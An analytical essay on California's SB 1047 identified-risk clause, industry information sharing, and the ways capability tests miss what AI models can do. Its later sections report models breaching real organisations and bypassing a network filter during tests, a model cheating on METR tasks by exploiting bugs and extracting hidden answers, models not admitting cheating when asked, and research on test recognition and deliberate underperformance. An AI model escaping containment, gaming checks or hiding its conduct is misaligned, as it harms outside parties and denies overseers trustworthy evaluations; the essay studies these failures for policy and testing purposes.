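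Weil's larger worry was that an AI disaster could cost more than the developer and its insurers could pay. Once a company is bankrupt, a larger damages award makes no difference to it, so the threat of one does little to make it careful beforehand. He welcomed the addition of punitive damages, which courts could impose after smaller incidents, but wanted the bill to base their size on the uninsurable risk the developer had created.

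He also suggested compulsory liability insurance for developers whose models didn't qualify for the exemption. That proposal has the weakness he had just criticised, because a developer that wrongly but reasonably believed its model was exempt would not have bought the insurance, even though its victims might have needed it most.

### Industry's objection that developers had to foresee everything

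The bill's opponents complained of the opposite problem. CalChamber wrote in April that developers faced significant liability for "failing to foresee and block any conceivably harmful use of their models by others". It argued that responsibility should rest with the user who intended the harm, not default to a developer that could not have foreseen it. Chamber of Progress, whose letter the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, objected that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones".

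This was wrong about the exemption, because the version of the bill that the committee analysed in early April already treated a declaration as unreasonable only if it failed to account for foreseeable risks or weaknesses in testing. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen how criminals would use a model, its developer kept the exemption. The definition of a hazardous capability also limited which harms counted, and the Attorney General had to find and prove a violation before a developer was liable.

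According to Brookings, the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This claim confused an unreasonable determination with perjury, which required a deliberate lie. A developer who invented test results for a harmless model could have committed perjury even if its determination was accurate.

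CalChamber had a better case against the duties the bill placed on developers without an exemption. The bill required them to have safeguards before release to prevent people from using the model, or a modified version of it, to cause critical harm. A company that publishes its model can't supervise everyone who downloads it. The safeguards only had to be "reasonable", but a developer could fairly worry about what a court would consider reasonable after a disaster.

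Foreseeability also raised a different problem from the one CalChamber described. A developer could lose its exemption over a weakness it had never heard of, because another company's discovery could make that weakness foreseeable. This seems fair enough if the discovery appeared in a report that the whole industry had read, but it is much harder to defend if the other company kept the discovery to itself.

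## Which risks counted as already identified

Under the identified-risk clause, section 22603(h)(3), a risk of harm or a weakness in capability testing was reasonably foreseeable if, by the time the developer released its model, someone on a short list had already identified it. In the California Legislature's April text, the list consisted of:

- any other developer of a "comparable or comparably powerful model", which could have found the problem "through risk assessment, capability testing, or other means";
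- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards;
- the Frontier Model Division;
- any independent standard-setting or capability-testing organisation that NIST or the Division had cited.

The problem also had to be "applicable", presumably to the model that the developer was releasing.

The California Legislature's February text named the United States AI Safety Institute, a new unit inside NIST, so naming NIST itself in the amendment of 16 April lengthened the list. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the industry coalition led by CalChamber instead asked the state to let the institute finish its work before tying any safety protocols to its standards. The amendment would also have avoided a dispute over whether the text still covered the institute after the federal government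 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI is still part of NIST, so its findings would have counted under the April text.

The list left out many of the people who find problems with AI models. The bill's definition of a developer excluded end users and companies that build applications on someone else's model. In the power supplier's case, the rival's report counted because the rival had trained a comparable model. If a security company had published the same finding after connecting hacking tools to the rival's model, the clause would not have covered the finding unless NIST or the Division had cited that company. The same would usually have been true of a university laboratory, since few universities train models close to the size of a leading company's.

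The words "or other means" partly closed this gap, because a comparable developer that had read and accepted the security company's report had arguably identified the weakness too. Leading companies read much of the same research, so a well-known finding would probably have reached the list quickly, but the Attorney General would have had to prove that someone at a comparable developer had read and accepted it.

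### How definite a finding had to be

The bill did not define "identified". A tester might write in a planning document that hacking tools could matter, try them for a day, or run a full comparison with and without them. The full comparison would clearly count as identifying the weakness. The planning document is a harder case, because a good risk assessment lists many possible dangers, including some considered unlikely. If a rival mentioned hacking tools in its assessment, rated the concern as low and did not investigate further, a court could reasonably find either that the risk had been identified or that it had not.

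One developer's finding was enough for a weakness to count as identified. If four developers had tested their models with hacking tools and seen no difference, while a fifth had seen a large one, the weakness would still have counted. The bill had no procedure for withdrawing a finding, but a developer could ignore a false alarm without triggering paragraph (2), which applied only when ignoring a weakness led to an inaccurate determination.

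A more serious problem is how detailed an earlier finding had to be. Everyone in the field has known for years that AI models might help hackers. If that general warning had counted, every wrong determination about hacking would have been unreasonable, and the rule would have come close to strict liability. But if a finding had to match the developer's tests in every respect, down to the particular hacking tools, hardly any would have counted. A workable middle course would be to count a finding only if a competent tester would have known from it what to change. The general warning about hackers doesn't meet that standard, but the rival's report does, because it gives the company a reason to connect the tools and run the tests again.

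### Findings that nobody had published

The clause did not require findings to be published. The drafters could have required this, as they did elsewhere in the bill, which called for "publicly available" price schedules and told the Frontier Model Division to "publicly release" summaries of developers' reports. Companies also do risk assessment and capability testing internally, usually before they publish anything. Read literally, the clause made a weakness foreseeable as soon as a rival's testers found it, even if the rival had not published the finding.

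*Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary broadly favourable to the bill, read the clause more leniently. On its reading, a risk counted if a similar developer, NIST or the Division "already visibly foresaw" it. "Visibly" is the commentary's own word, but a court might well have read something like it into the clause. The clause was supposed to explain when a risk was foreseeable, and a developer cannot foresee a risk from a memo in a competitor's files or take that memo into account. Courts are also reluctant to impose large penalties on people who had no fair warning of what the law required.

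The choice between these readings would have decided some cases. Suppose the rival in the power supplier's case discovered on 15 January that hacking tools made its model much better at break-ins, but published nothing until 16 March, two weeks after the company's release. The company would lose its exemption on the literal reading, but would probably keep it if the clause covered only published findings.

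A court could also have chosen a middle position and counted any risk a developer would have learned about through reasonable enquiries. Tort law does something similar when it treats people as knowing what a careful person would have found out. Under that approach, a risk raised in a talk at a specialist conference might count even without a written report, but one recorded only in a secret memo would not.

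The state's own files would have made the literal reading especially awkward. Developers that claimed the exemption after testing had to send the Division their methods and results, and the Division had to advise the Attorney General about possible violations. If one developer's certificate showed that hacking tools made a large difference, and the Division noticed this while a second developer was preparing a release, then both the first developer and the Division would have identified the weakness, even if nobody had told the second developer. The Division could have prevented this unfairness by issuing guidance, which was already one of its duties. If it had issued none and the state had then sued, the second developer would have had good reason to complain.

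### What made a model comparable

The bill did not define "comparable" either, a word that also appeared in its definition of industry best practices and its factors for jury instructions. "Comparably powerful" presumably extended the clause to models that were built differently but had similar capabilities.

We can judge whether models are comparable in at least three ways: by the computing power used in training, by general performance, or by the particular ability in dispute. These can lead to different answers. Suppose the rival's model is a specialist programming model, trained with a quarter of the company's computing power and weaker on most general tests, but equally good at breaking into computer systems. For a case about hacking, the ability itself seems the most sensible measure. But a developer that has not yet tested its model properly may not know which other models are comparable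 by that measure.

Comparability matters much less for some weaknesses in testing. Suppose a developer of small models finds that a widely used scoring program records successful break-ins as failed ones. The program will misrecord break-ins to large models too, so there is little reason to ignore the discovery because the developer's own models are small. Under the clause, however, the discovery counted only if the developer had a comparable model or appeared elsewhere on the list.

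A risk counted as already identified only if the developer that found it had a comparable model, though the finding could have come from a different model. If a leading company had discovered the scoring error two years earlier on a model that was weak by current standards, the discovery would still have counted, because the company had since built a comparable one. The same discovery by a small firm without a comparable model would not have counted.

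The wording also caused a problem when one developer's model was far more powerful than everyone else's. No other developer would have had a comparable model, so the first item on the list would have covered no risks. The leading developer would then have had to consider only the risks identified by NIST, the Division and the organisations they cited, unless a risk could be foreseeable for reasons outside the list.

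### Risks outside the list, including the developer's own findings

Whether the list was complete therefore matters. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* treated it as complete, stating that foreseeable risks "effectively" meant those a listed source had foreseen. This reading has some merit. Lawyers often assume that a legislature that names some things means to leave out others, and with a closed list developers would have known which sources to check.

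But the drafters wrote "if", not "only if", so the list need not be complete. Treating it as complete would also lead to an absurd result, because it included only "any other developer" and left out the company itself. Suppose the company's own testers connect hacking tools in February and watch the model take control of thirteen of twenty practice machines. The managers discard the result and claim the exemption. If the list were complete and nobody else had noticed the weakness, it would count as unforeseeable even though the company had already seen it.

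The better reading is that a listed source was enough to make a risk foreseeable, but not the only way to do so. The Attorney General could also show that a careful developer would have anticipated the risk. On this reading, the drafters had no need to list the developer's own findings, because a company that knows about a danger can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

Another possible reason for leaving them out is that testers should record far-fetched possibilities in a risk assessment, and they might record fewer if every entry automatically counted against their employer.

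### Why the release date mattered

A developer could claim the exemption before it started training, perhaps a year before anyone outside the company used the model. If the clause had covered only what others knew on the day of that decision, the developer could have ignored everything the field learned during training. It could even have made its determination as early as possible to limit what it had to consider. A release is also easier to date than a decision inside a company.

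As a result, a determination that was reasonable when the developer made it could become unreasonable before release. A developer might claim the exemption in January and learn in November, a week before launch, that a rival had found a serious flaw in the tests both companies relied on. Under the clause, the flaw would count as foreseeable. The developer would have to investigate it, which might take more than a week, but would not necessarily have to cancel the launch.

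The wording worked less well when a developer certified its model after release. In the power supplier's case, the company began selling access on 2 March and filed its certificate on 27 March. The clause did not cover a rival's report of 16 March because the report appeared after release, although the company could have read it eleven days before signing. The Attorney General would have needed another argument, such as what the company itself knew when it signed.

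Findings after release were relevant to the separate duty of periodic re-evaluation. But the clause did not set a date after which new knowledge in the field made an old exemption unreasonable.

The bill did not define "releases". Selling access to the public would clearly have qualified, but a developer might first give a model to a dozen trusted customers and open it to everyone four months later, and either date could be the release. Elsewhere the bill referred to "commercial, public, or widespread use", which suggests that a model counted as released once it had its first paying customers. A model that a company used only internally might never have counted as released, so it is unclear when, if ever, the clause would have applied to it.

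### How findings travelled in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, developers and governments were exchanging findings about dangerous capabilities in several ways. If California had enacted the April text and never amended it, the clause would have suited some of these ways much better than others.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models to describe their tests and results, are the simplest case. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that it was vital for AI companies to meet safety requirements, including publishing evaluation results. A system card has a date and an author, and anyone can read it. But a developer usually publishes it on release day, weeks after running the tests. If two companies release comparable models on the same day, neither can learn from the other's card before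 release, although on the literal reading each is responsible for what the other had already found.

Developers can also test each other's models. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house safety evaluations on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the results. Anthropic's tests mostly measured models' tendencies, such as flattering users, trying to preserve themselves and supporting misuse. They also measured whether models could undermine safety evaluations and oversight. That ability is more relevant to the clause because a model that has it could make a capability test unreliable.

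The models in that exercise were already on the market, so the findings came too late to affect their exemptions and could only have counted for later models. OpenAI (2025) says it had launched GPT-5 since the exercise. If Anthropic had found an applicable weakness before that launch and revealed it only on 27 August, the weakness would have counted against GPT-5 under the literal reading. It would not have counted under a rule limited to published findings, though OpenAI could have lost that protection if Anthropic had told it privately.

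Private sharing had become more organised by then. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House they would share information about managing AI risks with each other, governments, civil society and academics. The Frontier Model Forum, which began the same month, is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to exchange safety information voluntarily. The Forum spent about a year defining the scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

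The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*: vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards. Threats are attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them. Capabilities of concern include helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

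A discovery that hacking tools make a model much better at break-ins would fit the third category. An error in a scoring program fits none of the categories as neatly, because the vulnerabilities category concerns flaws in models, not in tests. Members may use what they receive to improve their evaluations, but the agreement seems better suited to sharing news of dangerous abilities than of bad tests, whereas the identified-risk clause covered both.

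A finding shared through the Forum is known to some developers but not others. A member that received it could hardly call the risk unforeseeable, even if nobody had published it. A developer outside the Forum might have had no way to learn about it, yet under the literal reading, that developer would have been responsible as soon as a member found the risk, even before that member told anyone.

A CAISI report would have counted as NIST's own work. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, was not on the list, so its findings would have counted only if NIST or the Division had cited the institute. The clause required a citation of the organisation, not of the particular finding, so a single NIST footnote to one of the institute's reports might have made all its other findings count, including those on unrelated subjects.

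The drafters did not explain what they meant by "cited" or "independent". NIST's website, for example, hosts the Frontier Model Forum's slides entitled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*, which may or may not count as citing the Forum. It is also doubtful whether the Forum is independent of the leading developers, who support it, or whether its work on information sharing and guidance would make it a standard-setting organisation.

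### Antitrust law and secrecy

Antitrust law restricts agreements and exchanges of information between competitors that would reduce competition, for example over prices or product plans. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the Forum designed its system to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum's information-sharing agreement allows members to use what they receive only for specific safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations, preparing for incidents and strengthening safeguards.

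These limits matter because a full account of a testing weakness may reveal commercial secrets. To explain how it brought out a hidden ability, a developer might have to describe its training methods or an unreleased product, so it may prefer to send a short warning with too little detail for other companies to reproduce the finding easily. Such a warning would probably be enough to identify a weakness under the clause, but the companies receiving it would still have to work out whether it applied to their own models.

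Some findings should stay confidential for safety reasons. A detailed report on how a model helped design a pathogen, or on an unfixed software flaw, could help an attacker. On the literal reading, other developers would still have been responsible for anticipating a danger that the finder had good reason not to publish.

As a partial remedy, the February and April texts of SB 1047 required the Frontier Model Division to set up confidential meetings where developers could share their best ways of managing risks, in a manner consistent with antitrust law. The meetings were intended for discussing models with hazardous capabilities, so they might not have helped every developer claiming an exemption, but they would have given the state a way to pass on warnings. By the California Legislature's text of 5 June, the drafters had dropped the meetings but kept the identified-risk clause, which still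 made developers responsible for one another's discoveries.

The Frontier Model Forum later warned that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear it will expose them to liability. It also wanted to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports, so that a company would not trigger a reporting duty merely by taking part. Under the identified-risk clause, sharing a finding would not by itself have made a company liable, but it might have helped the Attorney General prove a case against a competitor.

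### Models that reached real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both dealt with models that had reached real outside systems during tests. OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Fortune's report on it that month, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

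- **April:** The earliest of the Anthropic incidents takes place. In misconfigured tests from April onwards, its models breach three real organisations.
- **11 to 13 July:** AI agents that OpenAI is testing for hacking ability attack Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible.
- **30 July:** Anthropic discloses its three incidents.
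- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes a detailed report, as do METR and Redwood, two outside research groups.

Under the clause, a risk counts as identified when someone recognises the problem, which may be well after it occurred. Anthropic's models had breached real systems by the end of April, but if nobody had noticed, the risk had not yet been identified. An intrusion recorded in a log file does not count until somebody reads the record and understands it. The date would be harder to decide if an employee had seen an alert in May and dismissed it as a false alarm.

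Taking only these incidents into account, the relevant dates for a developer about to release a comparable model are as follows.

| Developer releasing a model | When another developer discovered the problem | When another developer had published it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | When Anthropic recognised its incidents, by 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic | 20 July, through OpenAI | By 26 August |
| Google or Meta | 20 July, or earlier if Anthropic had already recognised its incidents | By 30 July |

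OpenAI's own discovery on 20 July gave it actual knowledge from that day, ten days before Anthropic's disclosure, although the discovery did not count as another developer's finding when OpenAI released a model. Anthropic likewise had actual knowledge from whenever it recognised its own incidents.

The choice between the two readings could have mattered if Google or Meta had released a comparable model on 21 July. Under the literal reading, the risk was already identified, because OpenAI had made its discovery the day before. Under the other, the result would have depended on what OpenAI had told the public or its competitors by then. By 31 July, the risk would have counted as identified under either reading, because Anthropic's disclosure was public.

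Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July would probably not have counted on its own, because the bill's definition of a developer excluded platforms that provide tools for building and running other people's models. Hugging Face would also have needed a comparable model. METR's report would have counted only if NIST or the Division had cited METR, but this hardly matters because OpenAI published its own account the same day.

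Under SB 1047, OpenAI might have had to tell the Frontier Model Division within 72 hours of discovering that its agents were probably responsible, because reportable incidents included some autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. In that case, its report would have been due on 23 July. The Division could then have warned other developers, and it would have had to publish anonymised incident reports, though the bill set no deadline for publication.

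These incidents would not automatically have made anyone's exemption unreasonable. Reaching an outside system was not in itself a hazardous capability under SB 1047, because the harm it made possible might be far below the bill's thresholds. Wiener's next AI bill also required a risk of large-scale harm, but the California Assembly's analysis of it, *SB 53*, lists a model evading its developer's or user's control among the kinds of conduct that could lead to such harm. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to connect the breaches to an inaccurate finding about what a model could do.

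That connection is easiest to make if a test score leaves out what happened outside the test. A model might fail its assigned practice break-in but successfully attack a real company through the same network connection. Testers who look only at the practice score would then underestimate the model's abilities. After the 2026 disclosures, a careful developer with a comparable model had reason to check its network records as well as its scores, and to make sure its test environment was sealed.

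It is less clear how closely the incidents had to resemble one another. Anthropic attributed its breaches to misconfigured tests, while OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. In September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Whether that weakness had already been identified depends on how broadly it is defined. Other developers had identified by the end of July that supposedly sealed environments may have openings, but OpenAI may have been the first to find the particular gap in that filter.

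## How capability tests miss what a model can do

AI researchers conceded in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". That warning is too general to act on, but researchers have described specific weaknesses. A competent tester can correct most of them, or at least measure how much they matter.

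### Refusals and weak prompting

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. If testers ask such a model dangerous questions, a low score may mean only that the model refused to answer.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from OpenAI's preparations to publish gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure what the model knew. The team then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and the copy outscored human experts.

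A refusal is a real obstacle for a customer who can only use a model through its developer's website, but a much smaller one for someone who has downloaded the model and can train it further. A fairly short round of extra training brought the refusal rate close to zero without making the model less capable in general.

Even a model that isn't deliberately underperforming may fail a test because the testers' set-up is inadequate. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the research organisation Apollo Research pointed out in 2024 that models that fail when given only a question and no tools often succeed in a better set-up.

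Testers can hardly know when they have tried hard enough to bring out a model's capabilities. The natural standard is the effort a real attacker would make, but a developer can easily list the right techniques without meeting that standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a safety policy that lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but gives no evidence that the developer's efforts would match an attacker's.

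### Fine-tuning and added tools

The team at OpenAI tried to meet that standard. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Taking the attacker's role, they trained gpt-oss further on biology tasks, letting it search the web. Its scores rose on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become better at biology.

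The retrained model was still not much more dangerous than existing models. It beat OpenAI's o3 model by one point on one of the team's own biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already placed o3 below the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. The retrained model also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the original model.

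This comes close to what the California drafters wanted when they asked for outside experts who would modify a model to demonstrate a dangerous ability, except that OpenAI's own staff modified the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped with some of the testing. The negative result is fairly convincing because the team used OpenAI's best training methods, and few attackers could do the same. But it still depends on the team's ingenuity, and somebody with better biological data or a different idea might get further.

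Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models and found that it added little to what those could already do. They did not retrain the other models, so they underestimated what those models could do. Unlike most such errors, this one made gpt-oss look more dangerous, relative to the other models, than it was.

### Small computing budgets

Testers usually limit how long a model may work on a task, often by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Until late 2025 these limits probably did little harm, because most models got stuck early and gained little from extra time.

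In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reported that this was no longer true of hacking. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, far more than most testers allow. The models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. A developer that tested only with 2 million tokens would see the model fail 95 percent of the time.

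Developers can afford to test with larger token budgets. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, which a criminal could also afford. A developer that ran 70 tasks ten times each at the average price would spend $7,000, and it would struggle to argue that this was a burden when the model cost more than $100 million to train.

When a test's token budget is too small, it first fails to show what a model can do on the longest tasks, which tend to most resemble a real attack. AISI's practice network "The Last Ones" requires 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished it on less than 30 million tokens. Evaluators often report a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured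 in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. In the same paper, AISI's estimate of the best models' 80 percent time horizon on hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI nonetheless uses the 2.5-million-token limit when it tracks progress from one model to the next. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit keeps results comparable over the years but understates what models can do. That seems reasonable for measuring a trend, but a developer that quoted a result obtained under that limit as proof of safety would mislead its readers, even though the result is real.

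More computing power doesn't always improve a model's results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models with larger computing budgets on seven sets of tasks. The table shows the average gain on five of those sets when the budget rose from the usual level to the largest tested.

| Subject of the test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
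|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Command-line tasks (TerminalBench) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Programming (SWE-Bench Pro) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical questions (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains differed a lot between models. Testers already allow large budgets in programming, so budgets may matter there even though the gains were small.

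A developer can use results like these to decide when to stop testing. If the success rate has levelled off, the developer would probably learn little by allowing more tokens, at least with the same set-up. If the rate is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

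McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer. On the expert-knowledge questions, further attempts raised the success rate by 9 points without feedback, and by 25 points when the model was told after each attempt whether it was right. Someone trying to break into a computer generally gets that feedback, since the break-in either works or doesn't. A test that accepts only one answer gives the model no chance to use it.

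### What zero successes can show

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The probability that it fails n times in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen only failures can use this to calculate an upper limit for p. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is larger than about 20, the limit is approximately 3/n.

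| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate gets this result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | almost none |

A model can fail every attempt at a task it is capable of doing. AISI and McFadyen and colleagues both use five attempts per task, which is a common number. A model with a 30 percent success rate fails all five about 17 percent of the time, so if a developer sets it ten tasks of that difficulty, on average one or two will look impossible for it. Even with ten attempts, a model that succeeds one time in four fails them all about 6 percent of the time.

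McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it at least twice in five attempts, to rule out lucky successes. A model that solves a task 30 percent of the time meets that standard only 47 percent of the time. The rule makes sense for studying progress, where one fluke could distort the results, but in a safety test the developer may need to know about even a single success.

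An attacker can repeat attempts too. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 60. At AISI's average price of $10 per attempt, that would cost $600. In an attack on a real company, a failed attempt may alert the network's defenders, but an attacker who can practise on a copy first avoids some of that problem.

The calculation assumes that the test itself works, so the 1 percent in the table accounts only for chance. If the testers have connected a tool incorrectly, 300 failures are no more informative than three.

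A test with few attempts gives only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model had finished the cyber test "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. The first result is compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and the second with 26 to 88 percent. Two equally capable models would differ by this much fairly often.

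The other practice network, "Cooling Tower", is a better sign of real improvement. The April version never completed it, while the May version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If the April version had made ten attempts with the same 30 percent chance of success on each, it would have had only about a 3 percent chance of failing every time. So the earlier failure was probably not bad luck, and AISI attributed the stronger results to the newer version. Both versions had the same name. A developer that tests one version in April and sells another in May cannot rely on the April result, however carefully it ran the test.

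### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. It might refuse more often or, in the worst case, deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability. Testers would then record that the model failed to show the ability, and would have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

There is good evidence that models can, to some extent, tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six downloadable models. A simple classifier that read only a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use with an accuracy score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

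In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 downloadable models to judge whether a conversation was a test. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The models were partly just recognising the format of a test. When the researchers mixed formats and purposes, so that a conversation could look like an exam without being one, the best score fell to 0.622 and several of the stronger models dropped to about chance.

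The evidence that this changes what models do is harder to interpret. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests and 13.2 percent when the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer. Compliance fell by a similar amount, to 12.2 percent, when the prompt said the situation was real and not a test, so the drop under grading may not mean that models behave better because they are being watched. In one mid-sized model, calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points.

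These experiments also measured willingness rather than ability. The results give developers reason to be careful about refusal rates, but they don't show that any of the models deliberately performed below its ability. For now, the main reason to worry about that in capability tests is that models could do it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Roger, 2024) examined whether testers could recover an ability that a model was hiding. The researchers created models that performed a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task, without the password, was often enough to recover the ability. The method may be unreliable when good demonstrations aren't available, for instance because the model is better at the task than any person who could demonstrate it, and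 a hidden ability would matter most in such a model.

When the research group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the model cheated on tasks and reasoned a good deal about the test environment. METR was reassured that this misbehaviour was so easy to see, since it suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It added that an ordinary test before release cannot settle the question, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

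### Leaked, broken and exploitable tests

Test questions sometimes end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists it among the limits of current testing. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which may seem harmless when the concern is that tests will miss a dangerous capability.

Leaked test questions can cause a false negative when a developer compares two models, as SB 1047 allowed before training. Suppose an exempt model would answer 60 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly if they were all new to it. A fifth of the questions have leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right, so it scores 68 percent. A second developer expects its planned model, trained on clean data, to score 65 percent. The planned model looks weaker than the exempt one, although it is stronger.

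Faulty test items hide ability more directly. If a developer sets its danger threshold at breaking into sixteen of twenty practice machines, and five are impossible to enter because of a fault, no model can reach the threshold. The developer could only discover this by checking that a person or a known attack can get into every machine.

METR uses a collection of software tasks to estimate the time horizon at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment that the testers had missed, or otherwise broke the rules, more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon therefore depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that broke the rules.

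| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

Scoring the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have managed without one. Scoring them as successes assumes that it would have. Leaving them out sounds like a neutral compromise, but it removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, relying on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR writes that it did not change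 its conclusions as a result.)

In a hacking test, counting a break-out as a failure also ignores the skill it took to break out.

AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had attempted it, so GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't an isolated case. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, so testers need to examine what a model did rather than rely on its answers.

Tests can also be too easy or too short for the best models. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. AISI's collection of short hacking tasks has six that would take at least eight hours, and the newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even on the small budget. A developer can at least tell from a perfect score that the test was too easy, but not how much more the model can do.

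### Practice tasks and real harm

Testers can't let someone try to start an epidemic with a model's help, so they measure dangerous abilities with stand-ins such as written questions, harmless laboratory work or practice computer networks. These stand-ins can overstate or understate what the model can do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

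Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). A developer might be tempted to cite this as proof that its model doesn't help.

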